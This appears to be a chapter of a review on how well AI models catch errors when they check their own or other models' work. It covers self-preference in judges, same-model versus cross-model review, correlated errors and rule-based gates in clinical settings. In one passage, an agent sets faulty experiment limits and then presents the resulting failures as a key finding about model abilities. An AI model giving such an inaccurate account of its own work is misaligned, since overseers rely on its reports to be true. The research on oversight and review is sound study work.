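Jin and colleagues used the verdicts as feedback, with no better results. In each of five rounds, a model received the verdict and explanation and could revise its answer. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, similar to what Huang's team had found three years earlier. Only 1.5–5.9% of the initially wrong answers were correct by the end, depending on the dataset.

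Part of the reason could be that these models are lenient towards all wrong answers, not only their own. To separate the two effects, the team had all six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had given, without revealing which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. In the resulting matrix, each row is a judge, each column is the model that wrote the answers, and the diagonal contains the models' judgments of their own errors.

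A lenient judge has high acceptance rates across its whole row. An author whose errors are convincing has high rates down its whole column. What matters is whether the diagonal is higher than its row and column would predict. Leaving out some terms that allow for differences between questions, the team's statistical model was

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = v_i + g_j + d + s_i\,[i=j]$$

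Here $v_i$ is the leniency of judge *i*, $g_j$ is how convincing author *j*'s errors are, and $d$ adjusts for the dataset. The term $s_i$ applies only when the judge and the author are the same model. Judge *i*'s odds of accepting an error are multiplied by the odds ratio $e^{s_i}$ when the error is its own.

All six odds ratios were above 1, ranging from 2.3 for Lingshu-7B to 8.5 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. If a judge accepted half of the comparable errors that other models make, it would accept about 70% of its own errors at an odds ratio of 2.3 and about 90% at 8.5.

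The team used 1,200 answers, half of them correct, to test whether models favour their own answers whether right or wrong. That would be less worrying, because some of the favour would go to correct work. The judges favoured their own correct answers by 5–14 percentage points. Their preference was 7.1 points stronger on average for their own wrong answers, but most of that difference came from one model, Gemma-4-E4B. Three of the six judges showed almost no difference or a stronger preference for their correct answers.

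One way to check an answer is to hide it, have the model solve the problem again and compare the two results. When the team tried this on wrong answers, the new solution contained the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. In a separate scoring of 1,503 such cases, only 8.3% of the new solutions were right. Hiding the answer prevents it from swaying the model, but the model still reads the same scan with the same abilities. A checker that accepts an answer whenever the second attempt agrees with it will therefore pass most of these errors.

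The verdicts also depended little on the scan. When the team replaced each image with the most similar one in the same dataset, about two-thirds of the wrong acceptances and 70% of the right ones remained, so the change removed wrong acceptances only slightly more often than right ones. This doesn't mean the models ignored the image, because the replacement may often have contained the same finding.

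The 71% figure shouldn't be carried over to other settings. All six models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters according to their names, and open-weight (anyone can download and run them). False acceptance also varied by subject, and was 22–34 points higher on medical images than on general ones in a comparison of five models. The models in the terminal study were mostly larger and could run tests, so the gap between their 61% detection rate and the 29% here has several possible causes.

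### A better test with the same model

Jin and colleagues then designed a fix, MirageCheck, which uses the same model at every step and applies only to answers the model has already accepted.

Suppose a model answers that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung, then accepts this answer on review. MirageCheck first has the model answer the question again in a new session, without the original answer. Suppose it now answers that the fluid is around the right lung. The model next receives both answers without the image and writes a neutral question to distinguish them, such as "On which side of the chest is the fluid?" In another new session, it receives the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes. Finally, it receives that observation and the two answers in random order, without the image, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The original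 answer stays accepted only if the model picks it.

The second answer is therefore used to identify what needs checking, not as a vote. The model examines the image before it has information about which answer its observation will support.

MirageCheck cut the false acceptance rate from 71.0% to 44.8% when averaged by model, and from 72.9% to 39.5% when averaged by dataset. The two averages should agree but don't, though both show a large improvement. MirageCheck also caused more false alarms, which the paper reports in detail for one dataset, PMC-VQA.

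| Method on PMC-VQA | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 72.5% | 14.8% |
| Random extra rejections, as many as MirageCheck made | 66.3% | 23.1% |
| Ordinary review, then reject if a second solution disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% |

MirageCheck more than doubled the share of correct answers rejected. But greater strictness alone can't explain its results, since rejecting the same number of answers at random removed far fewer errors. The extra rejections could be worthwhile when a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one.

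The models started the five-round revision test at 41.2% accuracy. Ordinary review let accuracy fall to 38.6%, while MirageCheck kept it at 41.3%, so better verdicts prevented harm without producing many corrections. An agent can learn that its answer is wrong and still not know the right one. The weaker terminal agents similarly exposed most of their errors but repaired few of them.

MirageCheck also needs about nine model calls per answer, so the team compared it with a majority vote among nine ordinary reviews on two datasets. The vote accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%. However, the nine reviews ran at temperature zero, so the vote had little chance of beating a single review. Only 1,103 of the 2,400 cases had a verdict from every method, which further weakens the comparison.

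A smaller experiment gives some idea of why the targeted question helps. Five of the models judged claims about whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the top or bottom half. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when given the coordinate they needed, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. The relevant coordinate helped, but it should be enough to give the correct answer nearly every time, so the 57% result also suggests that these small models often failed to use evidence they were given.

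MirageCheck shows that a better test can catch more errors without a second model. A fair comparison between a self-check and a separate auditor should therefore give both the same checking procedure and the same records.

### Do models prefer their own work?

A model's leniency towards its own errors is related to self-preference, a broader tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had several models answer medical questions and rank one another's answers, then compared each model's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did.

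Hiding which model wrote each answer did very little to stop judges from favouring their own. The bias was about 8% smaller when judges knew who the author was. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own, so a model from the generator's family may be a poor substitute for an outside reviewer.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), it found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference bias and could make it worse.

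*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of this research has mistaken uncertainty for self-preference. If a model gets a question wrong, it probably found the question hard, and it might accept anyone's wrong answer to it. A fair test compares how the model judges its own wrong answer with how it judges another model's wrong answer to the same question. In reproductions of four well-known studies using this test, covering 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

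The matrix in the medical study only partly addresses this objection. It compares wrong answers with other wrong answers, but many of the other models' errors were on questions that the judge could answer, which makes them easier to reject. The study's statistical model includes a term for how each judge handles each question, but this may not remove the whole difference. Some of the odds ratios of 2.3 to 8.5 could therefore reflect gaps in knowledge.

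For the shop with the refund agent, the cause makes little difference to whether mistakes are caught, but it matters when choosing a remedy. A model that doesn't know the returns policy well enough to draft a refund correctly is also unlikely to notice the mistake, whether or not it is biased towards its own drafts. Better information about the policy would help with a gap in knowledge, while a bias towards familiar work would call for a different reviewer.

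Some errors also survive because the check doesn't cover the step where they occurred. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group. For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low for them to finish their work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer that compared this conclusion with the recorded results would have found that they matched, because the mistake was in the experiment's settings.

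## Does a reviewer catch more with a fresh context or as a different model?

A separate reviewer can differ from the generator in its context, role, model and available information, and it can read the work more than once. Seeing earlier agents' conclusions can lead it to endorse their mistakes. Developers often change several of these factors at once, so if an auditor catches more errors than a self-check did, any of the changes could be responsible.

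### One experiment with ten kinds of review

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to separate the effects of these changes. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each piece, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing part, making 150 in all. Reviewers then looked for errors under ten conditions, each covering all 30 pieces three times, for a total of 900 review sessions.

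In four conditions, the model that had written the work also reviewed it. It did this once in the original conversation, twice in the original conversation, in a new session with the original request, or in a new session with only the work. The other six conditions used three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash), each with and without the original request.

Song scored the reviews with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (here the share of findings that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found):

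$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A reviewer needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. The refund auditor caught 18 of 30 wrong drafts and raised 7 false alarms, so its precision is 18/25, or 72%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 65%. An auditor that rejected all 100 drafts would have a recall of 100%, but its precision would be 30% and its F1 only 46%.

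| Reviewer | Session and information | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | New session, work and request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | New session, work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New session, work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Same model | New session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same model | Original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
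| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New session, work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New session, work and request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New session, work and request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Same model | New session, work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same model | Original conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The scores are low partly because of Song's scoring method. A program matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Real errors that nobody had planted counted as false alarms. In a follow-up with a revised matching program, fresh-context review of the same 30 pieces scored 37.6% instead of 28.6%, and Song attributes the rise to the matching. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the scores. Because every piece contained five errors, the experiment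 also can't show how often these reviewers would reject sound work.

### A new session on its own

Fresh-context review scored 28.6% and the self-check 27.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Fresh-context scores also varied widely between runs, at 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) introduced the same-model half of this data. Its first version reported a clear advantage for fresh context, but that advantage came from the first run, and the corrected version withdraws the claim.

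The result also depends on excluding one run. Song, the study's only author, left out the third self-check run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been a model's output. With that run included, the self-check's average falls to 24.5% and fresh context does significantly better. The remaining same-model records also lack raw output, and Song calls them unverified. The outside models' records are better, with a timestamp and a model identifier for each session.

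Two details may have hidden a benefit of the new session. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-context reviews were in English, but the matching program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some correct findings. The errors were also all planted deliberately. A new session might help more with unintentional errors, because a model that makes one usually has a reason to think it is right, and that reason stays in the original conversation.

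Reviewing the work a second time in the same conversation scored lower than reviewing it once in a new session (21.7% against 28.6%). Of the nine conditions Song compared with the new session, only this one differed significantly. The prompt for the second review asked the model to focus on parts it had not mentioned before. Song appears to have scored that review by itself, so errors the model had already listed could have counted as missed and lowered the score.

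*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tests repetition more cleanly, using the same 30 pieces and a separate session for every round. One review found an average of 2.64 of the five planted errors, with 5.23 false findings. When the reviewer instead asked questions, received answers from a new session playing the author, and reviewed the work again, it found 3.03 errors with 8.47 false findings, and F1 dropped from 37.6% to 30.3%. Two unconnected reviews, which Song ran only once per piece, found 3.10 errors, but their F1 was 26.3%. Part of that drop occurs because an error found by both reviews counts as a false finding the second time. Merging the duplicates would cut the gap by roughly 40%, but one review would still score higher. For a shop that loses far more from a wrong refund than from an unnecessary check, catching about half an error more per piece might still justify the extra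 false findings.

### Pairing two reviewers

No single reviewer from a different model, including GPT-5.4, did significantly better than a fresh-context review by the original model. The evidence is stronger for pairing reviewers from different models. In the first run, one fresh-context review by the original model and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews by the original model found 64 (42.7%). All four reviewers received only the work. The difference of 14 percentage points is significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

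GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was the better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. It found 64 errors in its single review, as many as the other model found in two, so a pair that included it would probably find more even if the two models had exactly the same blind spots. Comparing the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 addresses this. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. This gain of 4.1 percentage points is not significant, and the interval runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 10.3.

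Swapping the roles could separate the two explanations. GPT-5.4 would write another 30 pieces, and both models would review them. If Claude then added as much to GPT-5.4's review as GPT-5.4 had added to Claude's, the difference between the models would be the more likely cause. If only GPT-5.4 added anything, it would simply be the better reviewer. Song used one generator and one outside model at each level of ability, so the data can't distinguish these cases. The table does show that using a different model isn't enough, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than the self-check.

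The overlap between reviews offers some evidence that a different model notices different errors. Song measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found, divided by the number that at least one found. Two fresh-context reviews by the original model overlapped by an average of 52%. A self-check and a fresh-context review overlapped by 60%, so changing the session seems to have had little effect on which errors the model noticed. Fresh-context reviews overlapped with GPT-5.4's reviews by 46% and with Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 37%. However, two reviewers that find different numbers of errors will overlap less for that reason alone.

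Even the mixed pair found more of the same errors than two independent reviewers would. The original model found 37.3% of the errors in its first run and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%. If they had found errors independently, they would have found about 96 together instead of 85. Both tended to find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones.

The pair behind Song's main result was also a favourable one. Across the three runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7%, and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. Song repeated the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public dataset of 900 older model responses in which people had marked the errors. Pairing two different models raised detection there by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. The models dated from early 2024 or before, and the two same-model reviews differed only in their prompts, so this test neither confirms nor refutes the main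 result.

### Thirty-seven models check one another

Lu and colleagues at New York University swapped the solver and reviewer roles, which Song's study did not. Their study covers 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks that range from sudoku to graduate-level science. The main comparison used 21 post-trained models. Each model solved the problems and judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The judge always worked in a new session, so the study directly compares review by the same model in a fresh context with review by a different model.

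Verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers the judge accepts, was largest when the judge came from a different model family than the solver, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model judged itself. Better solvers did not gain more than weaker ones from judging their own work. They accepted more of their own wrong answers than weaker solvers did, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

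Lu and colleagues think that a judge favours reasoning that resembles its own. To test this, they measured how similar two models' solutions were using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers and verifier gain was lower when the solver's solutions were more like the judge's own. If they are right, a judge from another family helps because it reasons differently, and family is only a rough guide to how differently a model reasons.

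The gap was widest for the strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which gained almost nothing from judging themselves. These models already check as they work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already caught the errors it can, another pass will find few more. Such phrases don't prove that a model actually checked its work, and four model families are a small sample, but the explanation fits the terminal agents that tested nearly all of their finished solutions without being told to.

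Part of the pattern arises because a more accurate generator leaves fewer errors to catch. The refund auditor's gain falls from 14 points to 2.7 when its generator is right 95% of the time instead of 70%. When a strong model reviews its own answers, the solver is accurate, whereas the models it reviews from other families are mostly weaker. It would therefore gain less from reviewing its own answers even if it judged every model's equally well.

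### Strong generators make mistakes that are harder to see

The arithmetic doesn't explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong answers. They may prefer familiar reasoning, as Jin and colleagues found small medical models do. Or their errors may be convincing enough to fool almost any judge.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge the solutions of all 15. When the generator was stronger, judges recognised correct answers slightly more often but caught a much smaller share of wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, so their similarity may explain part of that drop, but nearly all the judges showed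 the same trend.

Weak generators contradict themselves or make calculation errors, which a reader can spot without solving the problem. Strong generators may overlook a case early on, reason consistently from there, and produce a coherent solution with a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

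When a shop upgrades its refund agent, the new agent will make fewer mistakes, but the old auditor may also catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the error rate falls from 30% to 10% and the detection rate from 60% to 20%. In every 100 drafts, the auditor then catches 2 errors instead of 18, and the number of missed errors falls from 12 to 8.

A stronger judge doesn't necessarily restore the old rate. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as judges and found that the gap between them shrank as the generator improved, and also on the easiest and hardest problems. Neither judge helped much in these cases.

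### Current models reviewing one another's code

Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on requests drawn from 140 real software projects. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs without knowing which model had written each one. Reviewers worked in a fresh environment and could write and run their own tests.

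| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Detection rate minus false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 4 points |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 4 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 1 point |

GPT-6 Astra caught the most errors, but it rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so its approval was almost no evidence that code was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer by the measure in the last column, would raise the share of correct programs from 50% to about 54%.

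The three GPT models judged other models' code more strictly than their own. They accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations and 37–52% of other models', but they also rejected 14–34% of their own correct code and 45–61% of other models'. Most of the apparent improvement in error detection therefore comes from greater strictness towards unfamiliar code, whether right or wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own errors and 75% of other models'. This could reflect a preference for its own work, or it could be because Opus was the strongest coder of the ten and made subtler mistakes.

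These results are much worse than those of the terminal agents, whose first round of checks exposed 61% of their errors. The difference makes sense because an agent had already tested the BOBA programs and submitted them as finished, so its own checks had removed the easy errors. A program counted as wrong if it failed hidden tests from the original developers, and some of those tests may require behaviour that the written request leaves unclear. Three models had to agree that each request was specific enough, but people have not yet reviewed the requests. A reviewer can't be expected to catch a missing requirement that nobody gave it, although a business with vague instructions has the same problem.

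### Different models often share a mistake

Models from different companies often make the same errors, which makes a second model less useful as a reviewer. If their errors were unrelated, a second model would be valuable almost regardless of its skill. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on Stanford's HELM both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

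Some of this agreement is to be expected, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong answers. But it still makes an auditor miss more errors. An auditor might solve each problem itself and reject any answer that differs from its own. If it is also wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. If it instead picked its wrong answers at random from three wrong options, it would accept about 17%.

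More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with 5.5 points more agreement on errors, while sharing a developer went with only 2.2 points more. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, developer and design mattered more than accuracy. As models improve, using an auditor from a different company may protect less against shared errors than it used to. This could be because good models already answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors are on questions that mislead all models.

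Drawing judges from more companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the first five supplied nearly all of the panel's value. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of these errors are matters of opinion. Even so, the judges sometimes all departed from that majority together, so a unanimous verdict proves little.

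A second model can still help somewhat, even when models' errors are correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a system that chooses among candidate answers by agreement between several models. When DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the candidates, this system beat having DeepSeek judge them itself on all seven benchmarks tested. Because the system used several models as judges instead of one, the result doesn't establish how much of the gain came from using different models and how much from using more of them.

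Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, look more closely at the effect of model difference alone. Their checker model reads the generator's answer without writing anything, and a program records how improbable each word is under the checker. A wrong answer that the generator gave with full confidence may still be improbable under another model. On a broad test of knowledge, this method ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one with probability 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty and 0.50 for guessing.

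The gap in ability between the two models made no clear difference on that test. When Qwen2.5-7B read answers from OLMo-3-7B, a model of the same size from another family, the score was 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty did no better than guessing. On trivia questions, however, the generator's own uncertainty was often as good a signal as the second model. These models all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the method's value with current large models is unknown.

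### When a second model is worth having

A second model looks most useful when it is at least as capable as the generator and reasons differently. A cheap outside model can make review worse, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Song's experiment. Even a modest reviewer can help, though, when the generator makes many obvious mistakes. Pairing a weak generator with a strong judge can also be an alternative to using a better generator. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 points, and Zhou and colleagues reduced the gap to 2.5 points by filtering both models' answers through GPT-4o.

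The type of task matters too. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual questions. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a claim about chemistry takes roughly the same knowledge as making it. A refund auditor should therefore be better at confirming that three amounts add up than at judging whether an unusual kind of damage counts as a defect, unless it receives the policy that covers that damage.

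Song's data suggest that an outside reviewer helps more with prose than with code. On the tutorials, the six outside conditions scored 30–42%, while the four same-model conditions scored 17–25%. On code, the original model in a new session scored highest, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test either difference for significance. Outside reviewers also raised their own kind of false alarm, sometimes reporting that a real software feature or tool didn't exist, probably because it was missing from their training data.

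Reviewers beyond the second helped much less. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the best mixed pair raised the share of planted errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The shop can't predict from these figures how a particular pair of models will do on its own refunds, but it could find out with a small trial. It would collect past cases with known outcomes and give its current model and an outside model the same drafts, instructions and records, with each review in a new session. It would then compare two reviews by the current model, two by the outside model and one by each, counting the correct refunds they reject as well as the errors they catch. If two reviews by the outside model do as well as the mixed pair, the outside model is a better reviewer, and the shop should probably also try using it to draft the refunds.

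## What does a rule-based auditor catch, and what does it let through?

A gate is an auditor written as program code. It takes almost no compute to run and is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same verdict, although a test run may vary if the program it tests depends on the clock, the network or chance. But a gate checks only the conditions that someone wrote into it, so it always passes work that is wrong in any other way.

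The refund shop could use five common kinds.

| Kind of gate | Example at the shop | A wrong refund that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The amount is a number with two decimals | The wrong amount, correctly formatted |
| Required fields | The draft gives an order number and a reason | An invented reason |
| Permission rule | Refunds above $100 need a manager | $80 for a customer who is owed nothing |
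| Comparison with tool results | The amount matches the order record | The right price for the wrong order |
| Executed test | The refund program gives known results on past orders | An unusual order that no test covers |

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much mistakes like looking up the wrong order affect agents' final answers. Agents answered questions with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. In some runs, Gurram replaced one value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong one that would still pass a format check, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs.

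Gurram's own checking program caught these errors by comparing each call with what the user had asked for. A program could work out the correct call because the questions came from fixed templates, which real customers don't use. A simpler rule-based monitor, which made the agent abstain when a run looked suspicious, did no better than abstaining at random.

### A clinical supervisor with five gates

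*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026), from Duke University, is the most detailed recent test of a purely rule-based auditor. It describes a supervisor for medical language models, tested on five of them. Each model must attach a "safety card" to its answer, listing what kind of action it is taking, how confident it is, what information is missing, which tools it used and which patient's record it opened. Fifteen rules then check the answer, the card and the case, mostly through five gates.

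The schema gate checks that the card is complete and correctly formatted. The authority gate stops the model from giving a diagnosis or treatment directly to a patient. It also searches the text for content that doesn't match the card, such as a specific drug dose in an answer labelled as general education. The completeness gate blocks treatment recommendations while the card lists missing information, and it requires escalation when the model's stated confidence is low on anything consequential. The tool gate compares the patient number in each tool call with the patient in the current session, and blocks the answer immediately if they differ. The metamorphic gate compares answers to two versions of the same case. For example, the answer to a version with less information should not be more specific. This gate can run only when both versions exist.

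When an answer breaks a rule that the model can fix, the supervisor tells it what to change and allows two attempts. If those fail, the case goes to a clinician.

Several of the rules depend on what the model reports about itself. If it misreads a blood test but reports high confidence and lists nothing as missing, the completeness gate does not flag the error.

Wu and colleagues ran the supervisor under two protocols. With handoff, the supervisor withholds every answer it blocks or escalates, and a clinician is meant to take over. In the experiment, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" stood in for the clinician. Without handoff, the team scored the original answer as if the user had received it. The table gives results on 200 synthetic cases, from runs that included repair attempts and extra prompts to help the model complete its card.

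| Model | Broke a rule, unsupervised | Broke a rule, with handoff | Broke a rule, without handoff | Answers delivered, with handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

Wu and colleagues report that at most 6% of outputs broke a rule with handoff, and the highest figure in their main tables is 4.0%. Without handoff, the rate in the better configurations ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model. Qwen's rate reached 82% when the supervisor only blocked answers and never asked for repairs.

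The models differed mainly in how well they repaired answers. On these cases, with plain repair instructions, Sonnet fixed 21 of 22 answers and Qwen fixed 5 of 103. Qwen often failed to produce a valid card, which the repair step needs.

Advice that breaks a rule therefore isn't always dangerous. When the team trained Llama 8B further on 1,920 examples with safety cards, its unsupervised violation rate rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three benchmarks, mostly because it wrote malformed cards. Adding 400 examples of correct formatting brought the rate below its starting level.

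The largest test used Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios derived from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites. Without the supervisor, 24.9% of answers broke a rule. Adding the supervisor and repairs cut that to 2.4% without handoff and 0.0% with it. The supervisor reached zero while still letting 98.0% of answers through.

Wu and colleagues also added a "critic", which predicted whether an answer was unsafe and routed it before the repair step. It did not improve on the rules and recovery prompts. The critic was a small logistic regression classifier, not a language model, and it was weak. It ranked a random unsafe output above a random safe one with probability 0.63, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The result therefore doesn't show that a capable language model would add nothing as a judge.

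### What the clinician found

The violation rate is zero partly because the supervisor replaces any answer that breaks its rules with a fixed message containing no clinical content, and only then are broken rules counted. A supervisor that withheld every answer would also score 0%. The supervisor came close to doing this with Llama 8B on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 medical conversations written by physicians, where the violation rate with handoff was 0.0% but only 9.8% of the model's answers got through.

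An emergency physician reviewed 50 cases from the three-hospital test without seeing the supervisor's verdicts. The physician rated 5 of the 30 approved answers as potentially harmful, 2 of them at the most severe level. All five contained clinical reasoning errors that no rule covered, including a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological condition and an unsuitable drug.

That is one in six approved answers, even though the system's violation rate was zero. With only 30 answers, the true share could plausibly be as low as 7%, which would still matter in a hospital, or as high as 34%. A second physician might also have rated some of the answers differently.

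The supervisor had stopped the answers in the other 20 cases, so the physician saw only the fixed message. The physician rated none of these cases as harmful but found critical information missing from all 20. The review therefore can't show whether the supervisor was right to stop those answers. It also doesn't give a detection rate for clinical errors, because nobody counted how many harmful answers the supervisor had caught.

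### Rules and judges on the same errors

To measure detection rates on known errors, Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs of agents working with simulated medical records and changed one thing in each copy, producing 416 faulty runs. A rule-based checker and six open-weight language models examined each faulty run, and the language models could read the whole run.

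| Planted error | Number | Caught by the rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Order that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
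| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The rules caught either all or none of the errors in most rows. They missed every wrong code because the checker had no rule about codes, so their 71% catch rate depends heavily on which errors Ghafouri chose to plant. The judges missed different errors, and together the two methods caught 97%.

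The roughly dozen errors that both methods missed were all misreported values. To check a value in running text, a program first has to extract it correctly. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes the same difficulty. Its rule-based checker caught only 31% of wrong claims about formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), while comparing eight answers from the same model caught 67%. The judges in Ghafouri's test sometimes passed a run even though they had noticed the error. In a sample of 40 runs that they had passed, they noted in nine of their explanations that the reported value contradicted the record.

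Ghafouri's design can't measure the checker's false alarms, because only runs that passed the checker counted as correct. The judges wrongly flagged about 6% of those runs on average.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a rejection by code override a model's approval, never the reverse. An answer that persuades the judge is then still rejected if it breaks a rule. But the 97% also includes errors that only the judges rejected, such as the wrong codes, and a system that treated its judge's rejections as only advice could let those through.

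### Free gates and paid judges

If gates are free and judges cost a model call each, it makes sense to run the gates first. Afoud and Wu built an agent this way and counted what each part corrected. Their starting point was ReAct, a common agent design in which the model itself decides when it has finished. The agent in Afoud and Wu (2026), *VReAct*, adds checks that must meet four conditions:

1. The verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
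2. The controller enforces the verdict, so the agent can't ignore it.
3. Each verifier checks one level of the task (a single step, the plan that joins the steps, or the final answer), so a rejection identifies where to try again.
4. The number of retries is limited, and when they run out the agent abstains and names the level that failed.

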